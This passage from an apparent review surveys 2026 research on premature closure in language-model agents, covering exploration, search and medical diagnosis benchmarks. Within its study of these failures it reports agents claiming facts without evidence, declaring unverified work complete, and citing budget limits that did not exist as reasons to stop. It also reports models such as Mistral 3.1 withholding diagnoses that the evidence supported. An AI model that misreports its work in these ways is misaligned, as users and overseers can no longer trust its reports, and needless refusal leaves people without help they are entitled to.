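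Claude Opus 4.5 found most of what there was to find, and its notes helped. The notes from the three small models did slight harm, so an agent that explores only briefly may do worse than one that starts work immediately. Stopping early was only part of the small models' problem. Qwen3-4B stopped after about 19 steps in the household world, but in the science world it used 88 steps and still found only 29% of the list. Training it on task success alone reduced its average coverage to 18.8%.

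Coverage is a crude measure because most of what an agent could discover is irrelevant to any given task. An agent that opens every drawer in the house will score well even if someone only wants a lamp switched on. The experiment also gives the agent no task, and so nothing to commit to, which means it measures a skill that helps agents avoid premature closure, not premature closure itself.

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) had each agent move around a grid, where it could learn what a cell contained only by entering it. Some cells hold tasks that the agent has to complete in the right order. The tasks have meaningless names, so the agent can't rely on general knowledge. An exploration error occurs when the agent needs to find something new but makes a move that no reasonable strategy would produce, such as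 circling through cells it has already seen. An exploitation error is such a move made when the agent already knows of a task it can complete.

The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Exploration errors, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for about 95% of the variation in success between models, while exploitation errors accounted for less than 1%. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of this is due to the design, because an agent that fails to find the hidden tasks can't reach the goal.

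The best models had little trouble with this task, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time. In the second half of a run, Claude tended to head straight for the goal using information it already had, while Gemini kept entering new cells along the way.

Weaker models improved with fairly simple help. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 63% of runs by default, in 80% when its instructions emphasized exploration, and in 93% when it received an organized record of what it had seen and done. Much of the apparent failure to explore was therefore poor record-keeping, since an agent that loses track of where it has been will search the same places again.

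Prior knowledge can help or hinder exploration. When Park and colleagues replaced the meaningless names with steps for cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed at 25% and it made more exploration errors than before.

Agents can also use all their chances to investigate and still settle too soon. In one task from *Failing to Explore* (2026), a model looks for the highest point of a hidden landscape by querying one location at a time. Models often settled on a minor peak early and then used most of their remaining queries near it. Simple programmed strategies beat the models on every task in the paper. The paper's closer analysis of behavior covers only Qwen2.5-7B, which is a small, old model.

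In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models a limited number of simulated laboratory measurements to find the best candidate, such as a protein variant. Each measurement was noisy, so a high reading could be luck. Three of the models re-tested too much, spending most of their budget on candidates they had already measured. Another made the opposite error in one of the simulations and relied on single readings.

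Re-testing left better candidates untested here, even though it looks like caution. The three models had run short of new candidates that seemed worth trying. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced their re-testing, and on real protein data it led two of them to make much better choices. Checklists of diagnoses helped the medical students in a similar way.

Search agents also often fail because they never come across the right answer. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) sorted search agents' failed runs by the stage at which the error first became impossible to recover from. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, about 78% of these failures occurred while the agent was choosing a search direction. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tested whether agents could find the item that a user was referring to. In 70% to 92% of the stronger models' failures, the right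 item had never turned up. When it did turn up, these models picked it 87% to 91% of the time. Most of the doctors' errors in the Swiss hospital study were similar.

These failures include bad searches as well as short ones, but *You Know What I Mean* reports that several agents stopped making progress after a few tool calls. Claude Code running Opus 4.7 averaged only 0.25 unnecessary calls per task. It found the right item in 72% of cases, and using few calls slightly reduced its accuracy. A company that pays for every call might accept slightly lower accuracy, but counting only unnecessary calls would make the agent look nearly perfect.

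Visual puzzles make it easier to see how little evidence an agent has when it answers. In the Pro-Worlds puzzles from Sin and colleagues, an agent sees a large picture through a small window, which it can move up to 35 times before choosing from eight or ten answers. A program that reasons perfectly about the evidence needs 14.7 moves on average. Before any special training, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 5.3 moves and was right 14.8% of the time, barely better than chance. Practically all of its answers came before the evidence had settled the question. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 12.4 moves, close to the ideal number, but 98% of its answers were too early because it had gathered too little evidence from those moves.

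Larger and newer models also sometimes commit too early. In *MNIST-PRO* (August 2026), agents must identify handwritten digits that they can see only in part. GPT-5.6-Sol, GLM-4.6V and Qwen-3.8-27B were particularly prone to answering after seeing little of the digit. The paper suggests that the models know the shapes of digits so well that a familiar stroke is enough to prompt a guess. This is plausible, but the paper does not establish it.

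*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether models could work out the rules of 70 unfamiliar games by playing them. At least one person solved each game on the first attempt. *Schema* (2026), a later paper that uses the same games, reports that the strongest model won 71.4% of the time overall and 40% on the two hardest of the seven levels. A model can lose because it experimented too little or because it drew the wrong conclusion from good experiments, so the win rate doesn't show how many losses come from premature closure.

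### Settling on one explanation

An agent that has explored a little usually has a working explanation and may cling to it. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2026) found a version of this in ordinary conversation. When a user reveals the details of a task over several messages, models often attempt a complete answer before they have all the details, then rely too heavily on that attempt as more information arrives. The early attempt does harm mainly because its assumptions tend to carry over into later answers.

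A poor starting hypothesis has a similar effect on research agents. *DeepRewind* (2026) tested an agent that used GPT-4o to research a topic and accept conclusions along the way. When the agent began with the least plausible of five competing hypotheses, later evidence invalidated 46.4% of the conclusions it had accepted, considerably more than when it began with the most plausible one. The residents in the eye-tracking experiment also did much worse when a colleague had supposedly suggested the wrong diagnosis.

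Some agents stop testing alternatives altogether. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 rounds to hand work to either of two other agents, one of which was better. A good strategy tries both and gradually favors the better one. The language models typically picked one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. An agent that never gives work to the alternative can't learn that it is better, and the outage agent that skipped its check had the same problem.

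All of these experiments use an agent's behavior to infer that it has settled. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents what the model has computed so far. Mehta and Datta had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset most of whose questions require combining facts from different articles. The model answered each question ten times, with some randomness so that the runs could diverge.

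At the fourth step of each run, they recorded a hidden state of 8,192 numbers from a middle layer. For every pair of runs on the same question, they calculated the cosine similarity of the two states, which is 1 when the lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. The average over all pairs is their measure of "representational commitment":

commitment = the average of cos(*hᵢ*, *hⱼ*) over all pairs of runs *i* and *j*

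where *hᵢ* is the hidden state in run *i*. A high value means that the runs have reached similar internal states by that step.

Questions with more similar hidden states had runs that varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35). The pattern also appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B and Phi-3-Medium, and it was much stronger for Llama on another set of questions, StrategyQA (−0.83). A monitor using only three partial runs per question could predict fairly well which questions would produce variable behavior.

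The measure does not separate right answers from wrong ones, because it compares the runs only with one another and not with the correct answer. On 62 questions, Llama was correct in at least 80% of its runs, and the average similarity was 0.903. On another 21, it was nearly always wrong but mostly gave the same answer each time, and the average similarity was 0.932. The difference was not statistically significant.

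Similar hidden states may not even show that the model has committed to an answer. Runs that retrieve the same documents tend to have similar hidden states because they contain similar text. Mehta and Datta found that the overlap in retrieved text predicted consistent behavior better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once they controlled for this overlap, the hidden states added almost no predictive power. The association was also absent on the harder HotpotQA questions, where a warning would be most useful.

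The researchers also added an instruction to commit to one reasoning strategy at the third step. The agent's runs then varied 28% less than when they added irrelevant text of the same length. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the instruction (90.8%) and the irrelevant text (90.2%), and was 92.3% with no addition.

For these reasons, Mehta and Datta avoid calling the effect "premature". To show that a commitment came too soon, they would have to observe an agent settling and then failing to gather or use evidence that should have changed its path. They did not look for this in their experiment. The measure could still help an operator decide which questions deserve more runs or a human review, as long as there is a separate check on whether the stable answers are correct.

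### Declaring the work complete

An agent may find a good candidate answer and still finish before it has checked everything the user asked for. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, call this "illusory completion". They collected 215 questions whose answers must meet at least three requirements, and used another model, gpt-oss-120b, to keep a record of each agent's progress. For each candidate and requirement, the record shows whether the search results support the claim that the candidate meets the requirement, contradict it or leave it unknown. It also shows whether the agent appears to believe the claim. An answer is "underverified" if the search results leave at least one requirement unsupported.

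Comparing the evidence with what the agent appears to believe reveals four patterns. Suppose a user wants a hotel that has a pool and step-free access, accepts dogs, and costs less than $150 a night.

- **Bare assertion:** the agent states that the hotel accepts dogs, although nothing in its search results supports this.
- **Overlooked refutation:** a page it has read says that the pool is closed, but it recommends the hotel anyway.
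- **Stagnation:** it keeps running similar searches about step-free access, learns nothing new over at least three steps, and then answers with the matter still open.
- **Premature exit:** it finishes without ever considering the price.

A single run can show several of these patterns. Premature exit is closest to what doctors mean by premature closure, and overlooked refutation resembles anchoring. Stagnation is harder to classify because the agent has tried to find the evidence. If the evidence isn't available, the agent should tell the user which requirement remains unchecked.

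The best agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, and 52.1% of its answers were underverified. WebExplorer answered 36.3% correctly, and 72.6% of its answers were underverified. The other specially trained agents (Search-R1, ASearcher, HybridDeepSearcher and DR-Tulu) each answered at most 17.2% correctly, and at least 86.5% of their answers were underverified. Ko and colleagues also tested the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b with two standard search procedures, and between 63% and 76% of their answers were underverified.

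About a third of the correct answers from Tongyi DeepResearch were underverified. A test that scores only the final answer would treat these the same as fully checked ones. But only evidence from the agent's searches counts as verification. If an agent relies on its training for the fact that Lisbon is in Portugal, its answer counts as underverified, even though looking that up would be unnecessary. Some of the underverified correct answers may be of this kind.

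More capable agents made different mistakes, but not always fewer. Tongyi DeepResearch exited prematurely in 33% of runs, compared with 55% for gpt-oss-20b with ReAct, a standard procedure that alternates reasoning with tool use. But Tongyi DeepResearch made bare assertions in 20% of runs, compared with 7% for gpt-oss-20b. It seems to have addressed more of the requirements without always finding evidence for them. Switching from gpt-oss-20b to the larger gpt-oss-120b under ReAct raised accuracy from 36.3% to 39.1%, but also raised the share of underverified answers from 62.8% to 76.3%.

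Ko and colleagues also forced gpt-oss-120b to continue searching after it would have stopped. The average number of turns rose from about 44 to 71, and the share of underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 52.9%, but accuracy increased by only about two percentage points. The agent used the extra turns mainly to check the candidates it already had, and it considered fewer new ones per turn. Longer searches can therefore address the lack of checking in premature closure without addressing the failure to consider alternatives.

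Agents sometimes give reasons for stopping that may have little to do with the evidence. *HybridResearcher* (2026) examined the last messages before two trained research agents submitted an answer. One agent had learned from example runs and the other through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In 64.3% of submissions by the first agent and 72.9% by the second, the agent mentioned a limited budget, cited the effort already spent, or called its answer a guess. Yet half of the runs ended within about 44 of the 300 permitted turns. The instructions described the budget only as "limited", so the agents couldn't tell how much they had left.

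These submissions were about 8 percentage points less likely to be correct than the others for the first agent and about 10 points less likely for the second, even after the researchers accounted for the evidence gathered and the length of the run. An agent's stated reason may not be the real cause of its decision, but phrases like these could still be an easy way to flag answers that need checking.

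*DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding from SeekBench, another test of search agents, that agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. It also cites work on a system called CaRT, which found that models may stop after a certain number of turns instead of checking whether they have the decisive fact.

How often an agent commits too early also depends on the kind of work. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) counted premature commitments by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on tau2-bench, a customer service simulation. The models committed too early in 19.3% of 300 airline episodes but only 0.8% of 240 retail episodes, and their rates were similar within each domain. Testing an agent only on retail tasks may therefore reveal little about how it would handle airline tasks.

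## Tests that measure what a model asks and when it stops

A model can give the right answer without having the evidence for it, so several recent tests record which questions it asks, what information it gets back and how much information it has when it commits to an answer. They mostly use medical cases and logic puzzles, where researchers can establish in advance what information a model needs.

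### Why the final answer is a poor guide

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turns multiple-choice medical questions into conversations. One language model plays the doctor and another plays the patient. The doctor model starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and at each turn either asks a question or chooses an answer. The patient model has the full record and replies with facts from it.

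In one case, a 40-year-old woman has trouble sleeping, little appetite and no energy, and the doctor has to choose one of four drugs. The full record adds that she feels hopeless, has trouble concentrating and has lost 8.8 pounds. But her opening complaint already suggests depression, so a model that has seen many exam questions could well pick the right drug without asking anything.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, gave the language model Qwen3-30B only the opening information from the MediQ cases and did not let it ask questions. It was right 58% to 69% of the time, depending on the set of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. With the full record, it was right 86% to 91% of the time. Even perfect questioning could therefore raise its score by only 22 to 28 percentage points, and a model that knows more medicine could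 easily outscore one that asks better questions.

Accuracy can also fall when a model asks questions. Li and colleagues tested models that are now long out of date, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3. These models asked questions only when their instructions offered the option. With that option, their accuracy was 11.3% lower than when they answered immediately from the opening information. Extra information can't lower an ideal reasoner's accuracy on average, so the models probably handled the conversation badly. They did better when the researchers removed irrelevant material and reformatted the conversation, which fits this explanation. Having the model assess its confidence more carefully before each turn raised accuracy by 22.3%.

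Final accuracy in MediQ depends on what the model asks, when it stops and how it uses the answers, as well as on its medical knowledge. Li and colleagues say the quality of a medical question is hard to measure directly, so they measure accuracy and the number of questions instead.

*ALFA* (2025) tests how well a model asks questions separately from how well it decides when to stop. It uses MediQ to compare models that generate clinical questions, while the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, always decides when to stop and chooses the answer. Any real difference in accuracy must then come from the questions. But the score still depends on what the small model can understand, since a good question won't raise the score if that model misses the significance of the reply. The setup also doesn't test whether the model asking the questions would know when to stop.

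### One missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) scores the question a model asks. In its simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to work out how many are left. Of the model's three options, only asking how many eggs she had at the start is correct; the others are asking how many she ate and saying that it needs no more information.

The actual problems include school arithmetic, logic puzzles about the traits of an imaginary person called Alice, and plans for stacking blocks. They can be much harder than the egg problem. The logic puzzles have about 38 variables on average, and the model has to trace the rules back from the trait in question to find the variable that matters. Every problem is missing one fact that would settle it, and a program can check which choices are correct.

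The best models then available chose the right question more than 80% of the time in arithmetic, but only 40% to 50% of the time in logic and planning. They often chose the wrong question for problems they could solve when given all the facts. In the planning problems, they seldom chose "not sure" when it was an option.

Scoring a question in this design doesn't require a simulated user or another model as judge. A model also can't succeed by guessing the final answer, because the test doesn't require one. However, the list of options shows the model what it could ask about. The test also ends before the model receives a reply, so it can't show whether the model would stop at the right time or use the reply well.

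Li, Kim and Wang argue that their test also sets an upper limit on how well a model can do on harder problems. A problem with three missing facts becomes a problem with one once the model has found the other two, so a model that fails with one missing fact should do no better with three. This is reasonable if the model has no extra questions, but with some to spare it may recover from a bad choice.

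### Several missing facts

Huang and colleagues extended the QuestBench design to problems with up to four missing facts and let the model ask about them over several turns. Their collection, MT-InfoSeek, contains 5,251 problems in arithmetic, logic, gene regulation, medicine and the guessing game 20 Questions.

They explain the idea with an animal that can swim and could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The model can find out whether it has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. All three facts together always identify the animal, but no two of them always do. For example, gills and feathers do not separate the dolphin from the turtle. The three facts form a **minimal sufficient set**, the smallest set of facts that settles the answer whatever their values turn out to be. Its size is called *k*, so here *k* = 3.

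The model may not need all three questions to identify a particular animal. If the animal is a shark, asking about gills is enough. Huang and colleagues say that a penguin takes all three, but a question about feathers alone would identify it. The turtle is a better example of an animal that takes all three. Some sharks lay eggs, so the model still has to ask about gills after learning that the animal lays eggs and has no feathers.

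The main measure in MT-InfoSeek is **final sufficiency**. It is 1 if the information the model has when it answers leaves only one possible answer, and 0 otherwise. More formally, let Ω be the set of situations that are consistent with the rules and with everything the model has learned, and let *Y*(*ω*) be the correct answer in situation *ω*. Then

final sufficiency = 1 if *Y*(*ω*) is the same for every *ω* in Ω, and 0 otherwise

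Final sufficiency depends on the evidence the model has gathered, regardless of its answer. If a model learns that the animal has no gills and lays eggs, then guesses "penguin", it scores 0 even if the animal is a penguin, because a turtle would also fit. If it learns that the animal has feathers and still answers "turtle", it scores 1, and its mistake counts as a failure to use the evidence. The measure can therefore detect premature closure even when the model's answer happens to be right.

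#### Knowing how much is missing

In one part of the test, the models only had to say how many facts a logic problem lacked. They said nothing was missing in just 0.6% of cases, but they were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. GPT-5 gave the right number 93.5% of the time when one fact was missing, 50% when two were missing and 25.5% when three were. On problems with two missing facts, the models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

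The 0.6% figure probably makes the models look better at noticing missing information than they are. All of these problems lacked something, so a model that assumed every problem was incomplete would do just as well. Asking a model how much is missing is also a strong hint that something is. In the conversational part of the test, the instructions included a reminder that the information might be insufficient. Without that reminder, final sufficiency on the logic problems fell by 14 percentage points for the small model Qwen3-4B, though GPT-5-mini's did not change measurably. The medical chatbots that Handler and colleagues tested had no such reminder in their ordinary instructions, and they answered too soon in most of the low-risk conversations.

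The models also had trouble identifying which facts were missing. When they could choose up to four facts, no model picked exactly the right set more than 40% of the time with two missing, or more than 20% with three. Giving them the correct number helped only modestly. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 22% to 34.5% with two missing facts, while GPT-5 did no better with three (17.5% without the number and 16.5% with it). Lack of reasoning ability doesn't explain this well, because several open models solved at least 80% of the logic problems when Huang and colleagues supplied the missing facts, and some solved them all.

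#### Stopping too early and too late

The table shows what happened when models asked their own questions about logic problems with three missing facts. They could ask up to ten.

| Model | Had enough information to answer | Answered correctly | Average number of questions | Kept asking after it had enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 4.7 | 81.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B (high reasoning effort) | 90.3% | 95.3% | 5.1 | 81.5% |
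| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 67.5% | 2.8 | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.0% | 69.8% | 3.2 | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% | 61.8% | 3.7 | 23.3% |

Accuracy hides much of the difference between these models. Qwen3-30B had enough information in only 27.5% of its runs but answered 61.8% correctly. Each logic problem appears once with the answer "true" and once with the answer "false", so guessing is right about half the time. If Qwen3-30B had answered correctly whenever it had enough information and guessed otherwise, it would have scored about 64%, so most of its correct answers could have been lucky guesses.

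Gemini 3 Flash asked fewer than three questions on average, so it often stopped too early. Qwen3-30B asked more than three but seldom got the information it needed, which suggests it also asked the wrong questions. To separate the two problems, Huang and colleagues rejected any answer given before the third question. Qwen3-30B then had enough information in 53.2% of its runs, nearly twice as many as before, while GPT-5-mini hardly changed. Part of the improvement may have come from the rejection itself, since it signaled that the model needed more information.

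GPT-5 made the opposite error. It usually kept asking after it had enough information. It needed fewer than five questions on average, but there was no penalty for asking more. Final sufficiency alone doesn't show this error, because a model that asks about everything gets a perfect score. Many of the gene regulation problems have ten or fewer facts to ask about, so even a program that asks at random can learn nearly everything within ten questions. Final sufficiency is informative only alongside the number of questions or the rate of over-asking.

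The ranking of models also changes between subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro had enough information in only 38% of the logic runs above, but in 88% and 96% of runs on the two kinds of gene regulation problem with three missing facts. GPT-5 reached 80% and 60% on those problems and rarely over-asked. Neither model has a fixed tendency to stop early or late that a single test could measure.

These conversations also show that the QuestBench limit does not apply when a model can ask extra questions. When GPT-5 was told that exactly one fact was missing from a logic problem, it identified that fact only 58.5% of the time. In conversation, it obtained enough information in every run with one missing fact, after an average of 2.1 questions. A single-question test would have understated GPT-5's ability to find missing information over several questions.

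#### After the first question

Huang and colleagues examined recovery from a poor first question by comparing logic runs in which the first question was useful with runs in which the first was not but the second was. Final sufficiency in the two groups differed by no more than 5 percentage points for 12 of 14 models, and by no more than 10 for the other two. The comparison excluded runs with two poor questions in a row, so it shows that models can recover from a bad start, but not that they usually do. The pattern was weaker in gene regulation.

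On problems with three missing facts, models that asked more questions reached sufficiency more often (a correlation of 0.66), but the quality of a model's first three questions had almost no correlation with reaching sufficiency (−0.05). Persistence seems to matter more than good early questions when a problem requires several facts.

Models were more likely to recover from a poor first question if their reasoning before that question mentioned the relevant missing facts. General remarks that more information was needed predicted almost nothing. A statement such as "I need more information" is therefore little reassurance to someone monitoring an agent unless the agent also names what it needs.

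When the total number of questions was limited, models generally learned more by spreading their questions over several turns than by asking them all at once, probably because an early answer can show which question is worth asking next. In some arithmetic problems, however, spreading out the questions gave models more chances to stop early, and they did worse.

The medical problems also test the order of questions. They follow diagnostic pathways from published guidelines and textbooks, in which one finding determines what the doctor should check next. For pelvic pain, the doctor has to know whether the pain is acute or chronic before choosing an examination. GPT-5-mini obtained all the necessary facts in 121 runs on problems with three missing facts. It answered correctly in 82% of the runs where it had asked in the order of the pathway, and in 62% of the runs where it hadn't.

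The difference is striking because both groups got the facts they needed. But a model that knows the pathway is more likely both to ask in the right order and to draw the right conclusion, so the order itself may not have caused the difference. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the pathways to read, its accuracy was 98% when it asked in the right order and 93% when it didn't. Only 15 of these runs used the wrong order, so the comparison is rough, but the smaller gap suggests that knowledge explains much of the original difference.

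In 20 Questions, the models write their own yes-or-no questions. Huang and colleagues scored these questions by expected information gain as a share of the remaining uncertainty. In one set of games about animals, places and food, questions from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored almost the same, about 20%, but GPT-5 identified the target in 54% of games and GPT-5-mini in 42%.

The researchers then gave the same completed conversations to several models and asked each to name the target. Stronger models named it more reliably, so some failures must come from how a model uses the answers. ALFA does the reverse, keeping the model that gives the final answer the same and changing the one that asks the questions.

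MT-InfoSeek precisely measures what information a model had when it committed to an answer, but only because the problems are so orderly. Enough information is always available, every question takes the same resources, and outside 20 Questions the model chooses from a set of permitted questions. The test can't show how a model would act if the decisive fact were impossible to obtain, or if the right explanation weren't among the listed possibilities.

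### Clinical notes with a marked stopping point

In real medical cases, people have to judge when the evidence is sufficient. Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, built a test called Safe-Psych from 1,048 anonymized notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Each note has up to five sections, which appear in this order:

1. the symptoms on arrival
2. the patient's psychiatric history
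3. the psychiatrist's examination
4. the psychologist's examination, often with test scores
5. other relevant conditions, such as epilepsy or a stroke.

One note begins with a woman who arrived as an emergency, agitated, hallucinating and convinced that people meant to harm her. Several disorders could explain this description, and the later sections help to tell them apart. The next section, for example, adds that she has a psychiatric history and that her symptoms began after she stopped treatment.

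Two psychiatrists independently read each complete note and decided whether it contained enough information for a diagnosis. If it did, they gave the diagnosis and marked the earliest section at which the evidence was sufficient. If it didn't, they recorded what was missing. A senior psychiatrist settled disagreements about sufficiency and diagnosis.

The model sees the first section and writes a response. Another model, GPT-5.4, classifies the response as a diagnosis, a request for clarification, or an abstention. A diagnosis ends the case. If the model asks for clarification, it receives the next section along with the earlier ones. An abstention counts as premature if there are sections the model has not seen. Before its last response, the model is told that no more information is available. The model should ask for clarification until it receives the section the psychiatrists marked,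 and then diagnose. If the note never contains enough information for a diagnosis, the model should abstain at the end.

#### How reliable the expert labels are

The psychiatrists agreed on whether a note was sufficient in 90.4% of cases. Because they considered most notes sufficient, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a moderate 0.59. Another measure, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.87. When both considered a note sufficient, they agreed on the earliest sufficient section 94.1% of the time. They agreed on the exact diagnosis in 79.9% of cases and on the broad group of disorders in 89.5%.

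The labels for insufficient notes are the weakest part of the test. The two psychiatrists agreed that about 9% of the notes were insufficient and disagreed about roughly another 10%. Results on whether models abstain correctly therefore depend on fewer than 100 notes, many of which may be borderline.

The psychiatrists also marked the earliest sufficient section after reading the whole note, so hindsight may have made the early sections look more conclusive. When the two disagreed, the researchers used the earlier section. Both choices make the test lenient, so a diagnosis counted as premature would probably also be premature under a stricter standard.

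#### Early diagnoses and missed ones

Presacan and colleagues tested nine models. When asked simply for a diagnosis, the models gave the large majority of their diagnoses before the section the psychiatrists had marked. The researchers also measured how often models asked for clarification after the first section in cases where the psychiatrists thought they should. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral 3.1 did so more than half the time, GPT-5.4 about a quarter of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and the medical model Med42 less than 10% of the time.

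Some of these early diagnoses may not be premature closure. The instructions told the models to provide a diagnosis, although they also mentioned that more information might become available. The classification rules count a "working diagnosis" or "provisional diagnosis" as a diagnosis unless the model also requests specific information, so a model can end the case without committing to its answer.

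Premature diagnoses were less accurate than those made on time, whether the researchers compared exact codes or broad groups. We would expect this if waiting helps, but the premature and on-time diagnoses involved different patients. If the first section was already sufficient, a diagnosis could not be premature, and such cases may be easier. A better comparison uses the same notes, presented in full or in stages. Accuracy was clearly lower when models received the notes in stages and could commit early.

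In another version, the instructions were to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient, and otherwise to ask for what was missing or, at the end, to abstain. The models made far fewer premature diagnoses and more on-time ones, but they also gave no diagnosis for many patients whose notes contained enough information.

The same tradeoff appeared when models received the whole note at once and had permission to abstain. The table gives averages over five runs for the four models that the researchers tested repeatedly.

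| Model | Diagnosed when the note was insufficient | Abstained when the note was sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 (24B) | 24.0% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.0% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 14.5% |
| Med42 (8B) | 91.6% | 4.8% |

A model that abstained at random would do so equally often with sufficient and insufficient notes. Mistral 3.1 abstained on 76% of the insufficient notes and 58% of the sufficient ones, so most of its abstentions had little to do with whether the notes were sufficient. GPT-5.4 abstained on 30% of the insufficient notes and 14.5% of the sufficient ones. All four models could tell the two kinds of note apart to some extent, but none did it well.

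Whether Mistral's caution is worthwhile depends on the harm from each kind of error. If 9% of the notes were insufficient, Mistral avoided about 44 unsupported diagnoses that GPT-5.4 made, but withheld about 418 diagnoses that the evidence supported and GPT-5.4 was willing to give. That would be a good exchange only if an unsupported diagnosis did roughly ten times as much harm as an unnecessary abstention. (This leaves aside whether the diagnoses were correct.)

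Giving a model more time to reason did not solve the problem. When Presacan and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash use up to 128 tokens for reasoning, the share of insufficient notes it diagnosed fell from 24.2% to 18.9%, but with 2,048 tokens it was 23.2%. These are changes of about five notes, so they could easily be noise.

Safe-Psych can show whether a model waits for the evidence that experts consider necessary, but it is a much weaker test of whether the model asks good questions. A request for clarification counts only if it names something specific, yet the model then receives the next section whatever it requested. A model that asks for an irrelevant blood test gets the same information as one that asks about previous episodes of mania.

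### Diagnosing, asking or handing over

When a model abstains, one more fact might let it continue, or the case might need a doctor. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) made asking and deferring separate choices. The study showed models 50 synthetic patients, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the recorded evidence, which gave 200 situations. The models were not told how much evidence was hidden.

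In each situation, the model could give a diagnosis, ask for more information or defer to a clinician. If it asked, it saw a list of the hidden questions, chose one and received the answer from the patient's record. It then had to diagnose or defer. The list appeared only after the model had decided to ask, so the model couldn't use it as a clue that evidence was missing.

The three models chose the same action in only 63 of the 200 situations. Qwen 3.8 27B asked in 65% of the situations, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 65%. GPT-5.6 Terra deferred in 25.5%, more often than either of the others. Some of the difference may come from their settings, because the researchers turned off reasoning for GPT-5.6 Terra but left the other two at their defaults.

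Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had the full record, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. This looks like over-asking, because when Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, it diagnosed 44 of the 50 complete cases and got 35 right, so the record was often enough for a correct diagnosis. But nothing indicated to Qwen that the record was complete, and a real doctor might reasonably want a test result in addition to the symptoms and medical history it contained.

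Yang and Wu also checked whether Qwen chose useful questions. For each of the 105 times it asked while evidence was still hidden, they compared the answer it requested with a randomly chosen piece of hidden evidence.

| After receiving | Gave a diagnosis | Gave a correct diagnosis | Share of diagnoses that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer Qwen requested | 67.6% | 43.8% | 64.8% |
| A random piece of evidence | 57.1% | 38.1% | 66.7% |

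Qwen was somewhat more likely to diagnose after getting the answer it had asked for, but its diagnoses were no more accurate. With so few cases, the differences could be due to chance. In 24 of the 105 comparisons, the random choice matched Qwen's own, which reduces any difference. If the pattern is real, asking a question can increase a model's confidence more than its accuracy, much as an incomplete checklist did for the medical students in Berlin.

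A comparison with random evidence would strengthen other tests too. If a model improves after asking a question, only such a comparison can separate the effect of choosing a good question from the effect of having one more fact.

Having the option to ask did not clearly make Qwen safer. When it could only diagnose or abstain, it gave correct diagnoses in 52.5% of the situations and wrong ones in 16%. When it could also ask for more information, it gave correct diagnoses in 39% and wrong ones in 15%. Much of the drop in correct diagnoses could come from how the test treats complete records. In 25 of the 200 situations, Qwen asked when there was nothing left to reveal, and the case ended without a diagnosis or a referral. A practical system would tell the model that no more information was available and let it choose again.

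The most important limitation is that the synthetic records include the correct diagnosis but not whether a careful doctor would have diagnosed, asked or referred the patient at that point. Yang and Wu can therefore show that models disagree, but not which of them has the best judgment. Models can also ask only one question, so they can't show the persistence that helped models in MT-InfoSeek. A correct diagnosis after a question doesn't prove that the model relied on the reply. To check that, researchers would have to remove the evidence in the reply and see whether the diagnosis changes.

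## Checking evidence use and counting both early and late stops

A model can stop at the right moment without having weighed the evidence. Suppose an agent investigates outages at two companies. One keeps good logs, so nearly every outage has a clear cause, while the other keeps such poor logs that most outages remain unexplained. If the agent closes every case from the first company and leaves every case from the second open, it will usually be right without reading a log. It will fail once either company's logging changes. An agent might also stop because it has run its usual number of searches or because the case file looks short.

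If a test records only when an agent stopped and whether its answer was right, all of these agents can look careful. To find out whether the evidence affected what an agent did, researchers have to change the evidence and keep everything else the same.

### Investigations that officially have no answer

Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) did this in *Not Until the Evidence Says So* with Nautil, a dataset of 731 investigations of transport and chemical accidents, vehicle defects and server faults. Many official accident reports conclude that the cause is undetermined, so the right answer is sometimes to leave the case open.

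The model starts with a short brief, a few pieces of evidence and a list of neutral titles for the rest. The median case has 115 pieces of evidence. The model can request up to 12 at a time over up to 15 turns. It then either closes the case and gives the cause, or leaves it open and lists what is missing.

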